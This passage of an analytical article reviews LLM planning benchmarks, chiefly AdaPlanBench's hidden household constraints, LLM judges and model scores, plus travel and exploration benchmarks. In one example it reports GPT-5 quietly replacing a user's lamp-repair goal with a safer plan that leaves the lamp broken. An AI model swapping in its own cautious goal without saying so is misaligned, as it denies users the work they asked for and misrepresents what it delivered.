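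The share of attractions that the planner invented is a better guide to feasibility. In the grouped requests, this share rose from 1.3% at the easy level to 4.0% at the hard level for GPT-5-chat, and from 0.4% to 2.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B. For GPT-4o mini, prompted to alternate between reasoning and acting, it rose from 2.0% at the easy level to 17.9% at the medium level, then fell to 10.4% at the hard level. Other measures moved differently. For example, GPT-5-chat's score for spending time at highly rated attractions rose with each level, so "collapse" overstates the results as a whole.

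The budget scores are harder to interpret. Claude Code, an agent that can use software tools, stayed within budget on 65% of easy requests, 81% of medium ones and 28% of hard ones. But Chen and colleagues also gave a tight budget to 30% of the hard requests in the main set. If all of those had failed and the rest had stayed at 81%, the score would have been about 57%, so the tight budgets probably don't account for the whole drop. Expensive preferences may account for some of the remainder, but we can't separate their effect from that of the tight budgets with this design.

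TravelEval's preferences restrict which hotels, trains and restaurants the planner can use, leaving fewer possible plans. In WorldTravel, the experiment removes only the prices and the choice of hotel, and wishes that affect the timetable remain hard constraints throughout. WorldTravel's main outcome is the number of feasible timetables, while much of the decline in TravelEval is in how well plans match preferences.

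Differences between the models tested may also explain part of the disagreement. In WorldTravel, GPT-5.2 gained little from ignoring soft constraints, while some weaker models gained more. Most of TravelEval's models are older or smaller than GPT-5.2. The results suggest that extra demands make weaker models' plans less feasible, but they don't show whether the same is true for stronger models. A cleaner experiment would add one restrictive preference at a time to the same trip, keep the budget fixed, confirm that a valid plan still exists, and measure feasibility.

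### Travellers who disagree

When several people travel together, one person's preference may rule out another's. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu et al., 2026) contains 650 tasks for groups of two to six, and 77.4% of them include at least one conflict. Simulated users hold private preferences at four strengths: must, prefer, avoid and reject. If one traveller insists on hotpot and another refuses it, the planner can ask one of them to compromise or split the group for dinner, which lowers its score. Utility measures how well the plan satisfies the group on average, and fairness is the least satisfied traveller's score divided by the most satisfied traveller's. Validity is scored separately and requires the plan to pass nine checks, including opening hours, hotel bookings and complete costs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest utility and a fairness score of 54.2%, but only 8% of its plans were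 valid. The best validity score among the nine models was 12%, from Qwen3.5-Plus. The benchmark has no matching set of tasks without conflicts, so these low scores may be due as much to the length and complexity of the trips as to the disagreements.

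## AdaPlanBench: how hidden household constraints are built and judged

Most of the travel benchmarks state the traveller's requirements at the outset. AdaPlanBench, which appeared in June 2026, gives the planner only a short household problem and reveals a constraint after the planner proposes a plan that breaks it. This design, called progressive disclosure, tests whether a planner can revise its plan as new constraints are revealed. The design requires a long list of hidden constraints for every task and a way to check plans written in ordinary English against them. Liu and colleagues used language models for both, so the benchmark's scores depend on how well those models performed.

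### From MacGyver to 307 household tasks

AdaPlanBench takes its tasks from *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of everyday problems to be solved with unsuitable tools. For each problem, GPT-4 wrote a simple version, added a detail that ruled out the obvious solution, and then added objects that were probably no help. Human checkers classed 1,306 of the 1,683 problems as solvable and the rest as unsolvable. Of the solvable problems, 82% call for using an object in a way its makers did not intend.

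In one problem, a hotel guest wants to heat leftover pizza without a microwave. The guest has foil, an iron, a kettle, a hairdryer and some less promising objects, such as socks and a notepad. The iron must not touch the pizza. One person proposed wrapping the pizza in foil and ironing it. Each problem's reference answer is either a working solution or, if the problem is unsolvable, an explanation of why nothing works.

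AdaPlanBench needs problems with many possible solutions, but MacGyver's fixed lists of objects limit the solutions. Liu and colleagues therefore had a language model delete those lists, along with phrases such as "using only", and keep the goal. The pizza problem, for example, would become little more than how to reheat a pizza. A filter then kept 307 concrete household tasks that take several steps. It rejected requests for explanations, vague goals, decoration questions and tasks that prescribed a particular tool. It also rejected tasks that need outside help, since a planner could otherwise solve almost anything by calling a repair service.

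### Turning ordinary plans into constraints

The hidden constraints come from plans that language models actually propose. Each round of construction has five steps:

1. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-Flash each write several plans for the task.
2. An extracting model lists the tools in these plans and turns each one into an environmental constraint: this tool is unavailable.
3. For user constraints, the extracting model looks for an attribute of the tools, or of the way the plan uses them, and turns it into a dislike. A plan to iron a suit thus yields both a missing iron and a worry about high heat.
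4. A merging model adds the new constraints to those already collected from the same planner and removes duplicates.
5. GPT-5.4 checks the combined constraints from all three planners. It removes any that are vague, and any preferences that contradict each other or leave nothing acceptable, such as disliking both quiet places and noisy ones.

The three planners then plan again under the constraints collected so far, which pushes them away from their first ideas. After three rounds, each task has three difficulty levels, one from each round. The average number of constraints per task roughly doubles from one level to the next:

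| Level | Environmental constraints | User constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.76 | 10.91 |
| Middle | 19.61 | 21.78 |
| High | 37.73 | 41.79 |

This method produces constraints that matter to the task, whereas a randomly chosen ban, on telescopes for instance, would rarely affect how anyone opens a jar. But because the constraints block the usual approaches of three particular models, the method is biased against planners with similar approaches, which will run into more of the constraints. Liu and colleagues used three planners from different developers to limit this bias.

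The counts overstate how many separate limits a planner faces. In the paper's example task, opening a tightly sealed jar of pickles, the list of unavailable objects at the high level includes both "dishwashing rubber gloves" and "rubber glove". At the middle level, the user objects separately to prying under the lid, prying or levering with rigid tools, wedging metal into tight gaps, and using pointed tools for leverage. A plan to lever the lid with a screwdriver would probably violate all four of these constraints.

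### Keeping a solution available

Forty constraints could easily make a task impossible, so the benchmark uses MacGyver's reference solution as a safeguard. The extracting model may not ban any object mentioned in the request or the reference solution, or add a preference that would rule out that solution. If the pizza problem were in the benchmark and its reference solution used the iron, both the iron and the foil would have to stay available, and the user could not object to high heat. GPT-5.4 then checks for remaining conflicts. In principle, at least one plan therefore satisfies every constraint at every level.

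This guarantee depends on the checking model. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's decisions with those of three people on 30 tasks. GPT-5.4 removed 42.18% of the proposed constraints. Measured against the people's decisions, its false negatives came to 2.31% and its false positives to 3.72%. About 41 constraints per task remain at the middle level, which implies about 72 before the check. With that many constraints, even these low error rates suggest that people would have removed roughly one of the surviving constraints per task. That constraint may only be vague, so it would not necessarily make the task impossible.

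A reference solution that satisfies the constraints may still fail, because AdaPlanBench also grades plan quality. MacGyver's solutions are often odd by design, and a judge could easily mark down a plan to heat a pizza with an iron as unsafe. Grading the reference solutions the same way as the planners' answers would show how high a score is attainable.

At its high level, the jar task leaves little room for a plan, with 19 unavailable objects and 29 preferences. The user will not twist the jar against a countertop, lift and twist it, strike it, pry at it, run water over the lid, stretch a rubber band round it or use anything rubbery for grip. They also refuse to apply much twisting force without something rigid to steady the jar. Clamping the jar in a drawer and turning the lid with a dry cloth might be acceptable, unless a judge decided that the cloth counted as "tightly wrapping flexible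 sheets around a lid", which the user also rules out. A person given this list might reasonably say they couldn't open the jar, but AdaPlanBench would count that as a failure.

### One jar, four plans

The planner is instructed to give exactly one plan, with no alternatives or "if/then" branches. It is also told to assume for now that any tool it needs is available, and to start with a normal plan because preferences may come later. The planner is therefore meant to run into constraints, and is not penalized the first time it breaks one.

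At the middle level, the jar task has 14 user preferences and six unavailable objects: dishwashing gloves, a butter knife, a saucepan, a large bowl, a rubber mallet and a silicone pot grip. The following run is invented but applies the benchmark's rules to those constraints.

The planner first suggests putting on dishwashing gloves, standing the jar on the counter and twisting the lid. One LLM judge checks this plan against the list of unavailable objects and finds the gloves on it. A second judge finds that the plan violates two preferences: the user thinks such gloves are unhygienic around food, and doesn't want to twist a glass jar against a countertop. A simulated user, also a language model, then replies that there are no gloves but doesn't mention either preference.

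The second plan is to hold the lid under the hot tap, dry it, and twist it with the jar on the counter. Everything the plan needs is available, so the simulated user now reports the preferences it breaks. The user doesn't want water run over the lid or the jar twisted against the counter. The first plan had already broken the counter rule, but the planner had no way of knowing that.

For its third plan, the planner swaps the hot water for a dry tea towel and leaves the jar on the counter. This breaks a rule the planner was already given, so the simulated user reminds it. The fourth plan is to sit down, hold the jar between the knees, put a wide rubber band round the lid and twist. The judges find no violation, and the run ends with a valid plan. The same plan would fail at the high level, where the user won't stretch thick elastic bands by hand.

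### Environmental violations first

If the plan breaks any environmental constraints, the simulated user's first reply in this run lists all of those violations and no user violations. If the plan breaks only user constraints, the reply lists all of those violations. The judges check every plan against the full list of constraints, regardless of which violations the simulated user reveals.

Liu and colleagues chose this order because a plan that needs a missing tool cannot be carried out, whereas people sometimes relax a preference. That is a good reason to mention the missing tool first, but a weaker reason to withhold the preference. A person who disliked the gloves would probably say so immediately, even if the house had none.

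Under this rule, planners also get different amounts of information about the user. A planner that keeps choosing missing tools spends its early turns finding out what isn't in the house, while one that happens to choose available tools gets information about preferences from the start. The number of turns a planner takes therefore depends partly on the order of the replies.

A run ends in one of three ways:

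- the planner proposes a plan that breaks no constraint;
- it goes two turns in a row without running into a constraint that is new to it, which usually means that it keeps breaking known ones;
- it reaches 20 turns.

If the fourth plan for the jar had still used the counter, the run would have failed under the second rule. Liu and colleagues argue that such a planner has stopped making progress, and that allowing more attempts would mostly make runs longer. The 20-turn limit has little effect, since only one run in the main evaluation reached it.

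### What the scores count

The benchmark's main scores use the last plan of each run:

```
valid plan rate = runs whose last plan breaks no constraint
                  -----------------------------------------
                                  all runs

accuracy        = runs whose last plan breaks no constraint
                  and scores at least 4 on every quality dimension
                  ------------------------------------------------
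                                  all runs
```

Accuracy can't exceed the valid plan rate, because it adds a second condition to the same plans. The difference between them is the share of runs whose final plan respects every constraint but isn't good enough.

A further score measures how often planners break constraints that they already know about. For each turn *t*, let *F<sub>t</sub>* be the set of constraints that the simulated user reveals in reply to the plan, and let *D<sub>t</sub>* be the set of all constraints revealed on earlier turns. The repeated violations are the constraints in both sets:

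```
repeats in one run  = sum over turns t of |F_t ∩ D_t|

repeated violations = repeats in all runs / number of runs
```

Liu and colleagues calculate this separately for environmental and user constraints. The jar run has no environmental repeats and one user repeat, the counter on the third turn. They also divide the number of different constraints a run reveals by the number of turns. The jar run reveals one environmental constraint and two user constraints in four turns, which gives 0.25 and 0.5. A planner that tries varied ideas will discover more constraints than one that repeats itself, so a high figure is not necessarily bad.

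The formula can miss repeated violations of user constraints. Suppose the third plan had stood the jar in a saucepan on the counter. The simulated user would have mentioned only that the saucepan was unavailable. The planner would still have ignored a known objection to the counter, but the repeat would not count because the objection would not be in *F<sub>3</sub>*. Environmental repeats can't be missed this way, because the simulated user always reveals them. The published figures for user repeats are therefore minimums, and comparisons between the two kinds of constraint make planners look slightly better at remembering what the user said than they are.

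### Eight quality dimensions decide accuracy

A plan can respect every constraint and still not work. When Tian and colleagues studied 200 infeasible answers from GPT-4, the most common error was using a tool in a way that could not succeed, such as stapling tape onto broken glass. This accounted for 42.4% of the errors, compared with 16.9% for using unavailable tools and 9.5% for ignoring stated constraints. AdaPlanBench therefore has the three models that wrote the sample plans (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-Flash) grade every plan from 1 to 5 on several dimensions.

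The body of the paper describes four dimensions:

- *feasibility*: an ordinary household would have the tools;
- *physical plausibility*: the actions would have the effects that the plan expects;
- *effectiveness*: the plan would achieve the goal;
- *safety*: nobody would get hurt.

The appendix adds four more:

- *step ordering*: the steps come in a workable order;
- *concreteness*: the instructions are specific enough to follow;
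- *consequence awareness*: the plan deals with likely damage or side effects;
- *autonomy*: the person needs no substantial outside help.

Accuracy almost certainly depends on all eight dimensions. In the appendix, the judges score eight dimensions, and the accuracy formula requires the lowest score across all dimensions to reach the pass mark. Liu and colleagues also suggest that weak consequence awareness may have caused some of the failures, which would make no sense if only the first four dimensions counted. Whether the other four count matters because the ten tested models averaged 3.88 on consequence awareness, below the pass mark of 4.

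The pass mark applies to the average of the three judges' scores, so scores of 5, 4 and 3 pass, while 4, 4 and 3 fail. A 3 from one judge on any of the eight dimensions can therefore fail a plan unless another judge gives a 5. Changing the pass mark changes every model's accuracy substantially but mostly preserves their order, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

### Agreement between the judges and people

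MacGyver relied on people to grade answers. The automatic measures it tested, which compare an answer's wording or meaning with reference answers, had correlations of only 0.07 to 0.12 with human judgement. AdaPlanBench's judges must agree with people much more closely to be useful, and Liu and colleagues tested them in two studies.

Annotators labelled 166 turns from 30 runs to check the two judges that look for broken constraints, both of which use GPT-5.4. The judges found exactly the same violations as the majority of annotators on 149 turns (89.76%), differed by one constraint on 12, and differed by more on five. This is a good result, since each plan has to be compared with dozens of constraints.

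The agreement rate is less reassuring over a whole run. These runs averaged about 5.5 turns, so if disagreements were spread independently, about 45% of runs would include at least one. An error in the middle of a run can make the planner abandon an acceptable idea. If a violation is missed on the last turn, a failed plan is counted as valid.

In the second study, eight PhD-level annotators each reviewed 30 runs. They rated the simulated user's replies at 4.45 out of 5 for reasonableness and 4.66 for clarity. They also graded each final plan on the eight quality dimensions, using the same definitions and examples as the judges. The human score exactly matched the judges' average in at least 60% of cases on every dimension except physical plausibility and effectiveness. Across all dimensions, the two scores were within one point of each other in more than 80% of cases.

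The two exceptions are the dimensions that matter most to whether a plan works, and they are hard to judge from a description. Most people can tell whether a plan is concrete, but fewer know whether a given amount of heat will loosen a lid. A one-point difference can also turn a success into a failure, because the pass mark is 4. Only one person graded each run, so the study can't show whether people would have agreed with each other any better than they agreed with the judges.

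Liu and colleagues also report that the three quality judges are consistent with each other, with an average standard deviation below 0.30 on every dimension. However, the formula compares the judges' scores for each model, not for each plan, so differences can cancel out if one judge is harsh on a plan for the jar and lenient on a plan for the suit. The result is good evidence that no judge is much stricter than the others overall, but weak evidence that they agree about particular plans.

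### Objects for the environment, attributes for the user

AdaPlanBench's environmental constraints are all about objects, and its user constraints are mostly about attributes. Liu and colleagues reason that people do household tasks mainly with tools, so the simplest way for the environment to limit a plan is to take a tool away. Users object to a tool because it is sharp, hot, noisy or messy, and rarely to the tool itself. This division gives each constraint a fairly clear boundary, which makes plans easier to judge. It also lets the benchmark record which kind of constraint a plan has broken, which a PDDL validator doesn't do by itself.

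An attribute usually rules out more tools than a missing object does. If the butter knife is missing, the planner can still use a spoon handle or a screwdriver, but if the user dislikes prying, it can use none of the three. The lists of environmental and user constraints are about the same length, but the user's list blocks more plans. Any finding that user constraints are harder may therefore reflect how broad they are rather than the fact that they come from the user. Liu and colleagues point out that one preference can rule out many tools.

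On the paper's discussion page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and research, a reader asked a related question: whether the scores might reflect how the constraints were sampled. Liu and colleagues replied that the numbers of environmental and user constraints are roughly balanced, and agreed that a test with a deliberately uneven mix would be useful. Such a test would show the effect of having more constraints of one kind, but it would not correct for some constraints being more restrictive than others, as a dislike of prying is more restrictive than a missing butter knife.

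In AdaPlanBench, a listed object is either missing or broken. Such a list can't express other limits of real environments, such as a dirty pan or a full oven. *ADAPT* (2026) addresses these limits with a benchmark called DynAfford, in which planners must detect the state of objects and infer unstated preconditions. AdaPlanBench also leaves out power cuts, shortages of time and cramped kitchens, any of which could rule out many tools at once.

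Some of these limits appear among the user constraints instead. In the jar task, one "preference" is to avoid a large rubber mat because "I don't have space to set up bulky non-slip surfaces", which is a fact about the kitchen. Another is to avoid specialised gadgets that the user might not own, which depends on what is in the drawers. Many others are worries that glass will crack or a tool will slip. The likelihood of a crack depends on the jar, but the user decides how much risk to accept.

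The jar task therefore separates the two kinds of constraint less cleanly than the scoring implies. The benchmark can measure how planners handle narrow bans on objects and broader objections to methods. To test whether it matters that a limit comes from a person, researchers could write the same limit in two ways. "The power is out" and "I don't want to use anything electric" rule out nearly the same plans for removing creases from a suit, so a difference in scores would be much easier to attribute to the source of the constraint.

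## AdaPlanBench: what ten models got wrong

GPT-5 was the best of the ten models Liu and colleagues tested, succeeding on 67.75% of AdaPlanBench's 307 household tasks. Success means the final plan obeyed every constraint and passed on quality. The scores below are for the middle difficulty level.

| Model | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.75% | ± 5.23 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 61.89% | ± 5.43 |
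| Gemini-3-Flash | 43.32% | ± 5.54 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 42.35% | ± 5.53 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 35.53% | ± 5.38 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 34.53% | ± 5.32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.32% | ± 5.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.92% | ± 4.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.26% | ± 4.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.38% | ± 3.93 |

The intervals account for chance in the selection of tasks, but not for mistakes by the judges. GPT-5's lead over GPT-5-Mini could be due to chance, and so could the differences among the three Qwen3 models, even though the largest model is four times the size of the smallest. The 33-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro is too large to be due to chance.

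Randomness in the models' output doesn't explain GPT-5's lead either. The three GPT-5 models run only at a default setting that allows some randomness, so the researchers averaged three runs of each. They ran the other seven at the least random setting, and when they varied it for three of them, accuracy changed by at most 2.34 points.

Liu and colleagues conclude that size and general ability are poor predictors of performance on this benchmark. The Qwen3 results and Gemini-3-Flash's nine-point lead over the nominally stronger Gemini-3.1-Pro support this conclusion. But GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of its family, trails GPT-5-Mini by almost 20 points, so size seems to matter in at least one family.

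These appear to be the only published scores for AdaPlanBench. The ten models include none from the Claude or GPT-6 families, so the table probably understates what the strongest current models can do.

### Valid plans that fall short

Most failed runs ended with a plan that obeyed every constraint. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the highest valid plan rate of the ten models but failed on almost two-thirds of the tasks. The table compares the two scores for five of the models.

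| Model | Valid plans | Successes | Gap in points | Share of valid plans that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% | 21.8 | 76% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 90.2% | 43.3% | 46.9 | 48% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% | 56.7 | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 83.7% | 29.3% | 54.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 56.4 | 23% |

The gap consists of plans that met the household and user constraints but, in the judges' view, would not do the job well enough. Such plans account for 87% of Gemini-3.1-Pro's failures and 68% of GPT-5's. A benchmark that checked only constraints would have ranked Gemini-3.1-Pro slightly above GPT-5.

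Broken constraints account for the remaining failures. On average, 17.91% of runs stopped early because the planner kept breaking constraints it had already been given. Planners averaged 0.295 repeated violations of environmental constraints and 0.503 of user constraints per run.

### Where plans lost marks

Plans scored well on some dimensions regardless of the model. The ten models averaged 4.98 for needing no outside help, 4.77 for concreteness and 4.75 for the order of steps. They averaged less than 4.1 on three dimensions:

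| Model | Physical plausibility | Effectiveness | Consequence awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.69 | 4.57 | 4.76 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.62 | 4.37 | 4.78 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 4.43 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.68 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 4.28 | 4.00 | 3.87 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 4.22 | 3.87 | 3.88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 3.82 | 3.24 | 3.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.50 | 3.09 | 3.34 |
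| *Average of all ten* | *4.08* | *3.72* | *3.88* |

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to ineffective plans and a weak grasp of physics. This explanation fits the Llama and Qwen3 models, whose plans often would not have worked, better than the Gemini models, which scored lowest on consequence awareness, the handling of side effects. GPT-5's lead over Gemini-3.1-Pro is also largest on consequence awareness, at 1.08 points, compared with 0.52 for effectiveness. GPT-5-Nano's plans were slightly less effective on average than Gemini-3.1-Pro's, but it succeeded more often, probably because it scored higher on consequence awareness.

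The judges' standard for consequence awareness is demanding. In their scoring guide's example, water has spilled on a floor. A plan to mop until the floor is dry and then point a small fan at it scores 3, which is below the pass mark. The plan that scores 5 adds a second wipe with fresh water and a sign or spoken warning about the wet floor. The prompt does tell planners to mitigate side effects, but many people would be happy with the first plan, so some of the plans that failed on this dimension would probably have satisfied a real user.

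### Moving the pass mark

The researchers recalculated accuracy with seven different pass marks. Five of them appear here:

| Model | 3.00 | 3.66 | 4.00 | 4.33 | 5.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.69% | 77.52% | 67.75% | 53.75% | 14.66% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 77.20% | 68.73% | 61.89% | 52.44% | 20.85% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.06% | 55.05% | 43.32% | 28.99% | 5.54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 68.73% | 49.84% | 34.53% | 24.10% | 3.26% |
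| GPT-5-Nano | 54.40% | 47.88% | 42.35% | 32.57% | 9.45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.41% | 26.06% | 17.92% | 12.38% | 2.93% |

A pass mark of 4 is a reasonable compromise. A mark of 3 would pass plans with significant limitations that keep them from fully accomplishing the task, which is how the guide describes a 3 for effectiveness. A mark of 5 would be too strict, since a plan would need 24 perfect scores, one from each of the three judges on each of the eight dimensions. Still, nothing about household tasks makes 4 the right choice, and a mark one step lower would have put GPT-5 at 77.52%.

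The choice of pass mark also affects how the models compare. GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini hold the top two places at every mark, though they swap places at the strictest marks, and the Qwen3 models stay at or near the bottom. The middle of the ranking is less stable. GPT-5-Nano comes sixth at a pass mark of 3, fourth at 4 and third at 5. Gemini-3-Flash's nine-point lead over Gemini-3.1-Pro shrinks to a third of a point at a mark of 3, which weakens the case that the smaller model is better at planning.

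These figures also split the gap between valid and successful plans into two parts. Of Gemini-3.1-Pro's 56.7-point gap, 34.2 points come from plans that averaged at least 3 on every dimension but below 4 on at least one. The other 22.5 points come from plans that averaged below 3 on at least one dimension, which is a serious fault by any reading of the guide. For GPT-5, the two parts are 16.9 and 4.9 points. More than half of each model's gap therefore depends on how strict the judges are meant to be, but Gemini-3.1-Pro still produced valid plans with serious faults more than four times as often as GPT-5.

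### Two failed plans

Asked to unclog a toilet, Gemini-3.1-Pro planned to fill a large bowl with ice cubes, slide them gently into the toilet and flush immediately, so that the mass of ice would force the clog through the pipe. Two judges gave the plan a 1 for physical plausibility and one gave it a 2, for an average of 1.33. Ice floats, and the cubes would separate and move with the water, so they would put little pressure on the clog.

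The plan's wording suggests why the model proposed something so odd. It specifies no splashing, no waiting, and no leftover object that has touched toilet water, probably because the simulated user had already objected to these things. A plunger would touch the water, and soaking the clog in hot water and soap would take time. Gemini-3.1-Pro's plan seemed to meet each objection but no longer included anything that could shift a clog.

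GPT-5 made a different mistake when the task was to fix the damaged wiring of a table lamp. Its plan has eight steps:

1. Put the lamp on a towel, wear safety glasses, and unplug it.
2. Remove the bulb and the shade.
3. Find the damaged part of the cord and wipe it clean.
4. Tie a plastic bag over the plug so that nobody can use it.
5. Write a warning and the date on the bag.
6. Coil the cord loosely without bending the damaged part.
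7. Put the lamp in a box with a lid.
8. Store the box out of the way and tidy up.

GPT-5's plan leaves the lamp broken, and the judges gave it 1.33 for effectiveness, although its steps are possible, safe and in a sensible order. GPT-5 had replaced the user's goal with a safer one. Models in HEAL's tests made a similar substitution when they grabbed the trousers because there was no cat to stroke.

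If the constraints had ruled out every tool for repairing a cord, putting the lamp away might be the responsible choice. A helpful planner would tell the user that it couldn't find a safe repair. That honest answer would also fail, because AdaPlanBench requires exactly one plan that accomplishes the task.

Another Gemini-3.1-Pro plan was to smooth a wrinkled shirt by leaving it under a mattress for an hour. The plan includes no heat, moisture or stretching by hand, the usual ways to remove creases. The constraints seem to have led the model to leave them out. The plan scored 1.67 for effectiveness.

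### More constraints and a running list

Accuracy and the valid plan rate both fell as the number of constraints rose from the low level to the high one. The tasks are the same at each level, so differences between tasks can't explain the decline, as they might in the travel benchmarks. But at higher levels, planners have more constraints to keep track of and fewer good solutions to choose from. Even a person who remembered all 80 or so constraints at the high level might produce a mediocre plan, because the constraints would have ruled out the better ones.

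Liu and colleagues also compared plan quality from turn to turn within runs. Scores generally declined as the simulated user revealed more constraints, though less for stronger models, and effectiveness was especially poor in the last turns. This is weaker evidence that accumulating constraints harm planning, because a run ends as soon as its plan is valid. The late turns therefore come only from runs that have not yet found a valid plan, and those runs probably involve harder tasks.

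To test whether planners were simply losing track of constraints, AdaPlanBench gave four models a list of every constraint revealed so far, updated at each turn. The models already had this information, but it was scattered across several messages. The list typically raised the valid plan rate by 5 to 15 points, but accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models.

AdaPlanBench describes the list as limited help, but a small gain in accuracy is about what one would expect. Only 38% of Gemini-3.1-Pro's valid plans were good enough to succeed. If a list raised such a model's share of valid plans by 10 percentage points, and the extra plans succeeded at the same rate, its accuracy would rise by about 4 points. For a model like Qwen3-14B, the gain would be about 2 points. The list seems to have reduced forgetting, as intended, but forgetting was never the main reason for failure.

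The list contained only constraints that the planner had already run into. The Hugging Face reader who asked about sampling also suggested stating all the constraints at the start and comparing the results with those from the usual gradual disclosure. That experiment would show how much of the difficulty comes from discovering constraints and how much from planning around them.

### Feedback on quality

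Poor quality caused most of the failures, so AdaPlanBench also gave planners feedback on quality in runs that had ended with a valid but inadequate plan. The simulated user explained which quality dimensions had failed and why, and the planner had up to six more turns to improve the plan. If a revised plan broke a constraint, the simulated user went back to reporting violations.

Accuracy rose by only about 10 points, while the valid plan rate fell by roughly 40 points for the two open models and 20 points for the two proprietary ones. Planners repaired some faults but often broke constraints that their earlier plans had satisfied. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models gave too much weight to the latest message, fixing the fault it described but neglecting what the user had said before.

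Another possible explanation is that the earlier plan satisfied a constraint the planner had not been told about. Suppose a planner at the middle level has found a valid way to open the jar of pickles, but the judges think its grip is too weak. The planner adds a silicone pot grip, which is on the list of missing objects. If nobody had mentioned the pot grip before, the new plan breaks a constraint that the old one met, even though the planner hasn't forgotten anything.

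With about 41 constraints per task and only five or six turns per run, many constraints are likely still hidden when a planner reaches its first valid plan. The fall in valid plans therefore includes both cases where the planner forgot a constraint and cases where it happened to break one it hadn't been told about. Counting only violations of constraints the simulated user had already revealed would separate the two. Either way, a user who asks for a better plan risks getting one they can't use, so a system should keep the earlier valid plan as a fallback.

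### Are user constraints harder?

The researchers ran the benchmark with only environmental constraints, with only user constraints, and with both. Every model they tested this way did worse with user constraints alone than with environmental constraints alone, and worst with both. Liu and colleagues cited this experiment on Hugging Face as a partial answer to the reader.

The result for both kinds of constraint together is unsurprising, because that condition has about twice as many constraints as either of the others. The order in which the simulated user reveals constraints can't explain the difference between the two conditions with only one kind, because the user has nothing to hold back in either. The number of constraints explains a little of the difference, since the middle level has 11% more user constraints than environmental ones.

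The greater breadth of the user constraints probably explains much more. At the low level, the jar task has three missing objects: a butter knife, a large bowl and a rubber mallet. It has seven user constraints, which rule out cleaning gloves, single-purpose gadgets, tightening straps, sharp tools, prying, striking the jar, and twisting it under a running tap. Consider six ordinary ways to open the jar:

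- twist the lid while wearing washing-up gloves;
- pry up the edge of the lid with a spoon handle;
- knock the jar against the counter;
- run hot water over the lid, dry it, and then twist;
- twist the lid with a dry tea towel;
- put a rubber band round the lid and twist.

The missing objects rule out none of these, but the user's dislikes rule out the gloves, the prying and the knocking. A planner's first idea could succeed under the environmental constraints alone, but would have an even chance of failing under the user constraints alone.

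Broad constraints are also easier to break repeatedly, because the planner has to recognise that the same objection applies to each new tool or method. This may be why planners repeated more user violations than environmental ones.

So the finding holds for the constraints in this benchmark, but it is weak evidence that user constraints are generally harder for planners to follow than environmental ones. CostBench's comparison of banned tools and changed preferences had the same problem in reverse, and the soft constraints in WorldTravel's experiment barely restricted the timetable. In all three benchmarks, the harder constraints may just be the ones that rule out more plans.

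AdaPlanBench's materials would allow a fairer test. Researchers could count how many of the plans written during the benchmark's construction each constraint rules out, then compare environmental and user constraints that rule out similar numbers. If user constraints were still harder, the reason would have to be something other than breadth, such as vaguer wording.

### Does exploring help?

Models that ran into more new constraints per turn tended to be more accurate. Across the ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.898 for environmental constraints and 0.919 for user constraints. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of exploration, because a planner that tries more varied ideas learns more about the house and the user.

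Ten models is a small sample for such a claim. Even if all ten were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.98. But they aren't, because three are from the GPT-5 family, three from Qwen3 and two from Gemini. With only five independent families, a correlation of 0.9 would be compatible with almost no true relationship. GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini also have the highest values on all three measures, so the result could largely reflect how those two differ from the rest.

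Longer plans could also produce the correlation without any exploration, because the more objects a plan uses, the more hidden constraints it is likely to hit. GPT-5's plan for the lamp lists nine objects, and its plan for juicing an orange lists eleven, including tongs, chopsticks and a freezer. Gemini-3.1-Pro's plans for the toilet and the shirt list four and three. A detailed plan can also address more side effects, which would raise its quality score. These four plans are weak evidence because they were chosen to illustrate errors, but comparing plans of similar length could help test this explanation.

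*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from several of the same researchers, tested how well models explore by running experiments. It gave models a series of cases from areas such as finance and healthcare, each with four possible actions. A hidden rule determined which action was best, and the rule changed partway through without notice. Before each batch of cases, a model could invent test cases and see how well each action would do. The main score runs from 0 for random choices to 100 for perfect ones.

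Among the eight models, those that tried more test cases generally scored higher. The four that tried the most, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, also had the four highest scores. The rank correlation between the number of test cases and the score is about 0.90, close to the figures for AdaPlanBench.

Wang and colleagues then required models to try a minimum number of test cases before every batch. The average number of different test cases rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but the average score fell by 2 points. When they instead let the models continue to see the details and results of completed cases, the average score rose by 9.4 points. They conclude that models choose uninformative tests, although they did not measure how informative the tests were.

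This result shows that exploration and success can have a correlation of 0.9 even when making models explore more does not help them. It doesn't refute the claim about AdaPlanBench, because inferring a numerical rule is a different task from planning a household task such as opening a jar. To test the claim in household tasks, researchers would need to instruct planners to vary their ideas more and see whether accuracy rises.

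## TREK: unstated needs and impossible trips

In AdaPlanBench, a simulated user reveals a hidden constraint once a plan breaks it. TREK, the travel benchmark by Qi and colleagues, gives the planner no such feedback. A request may say "with children" or "elderly travelers", and the planner has to infer what those travellers need from the hotel, the sights and the car before it submits its only plan. A third of the trips are impossible, and the planner should refuse them for the right reason.

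### An invented world that adds up

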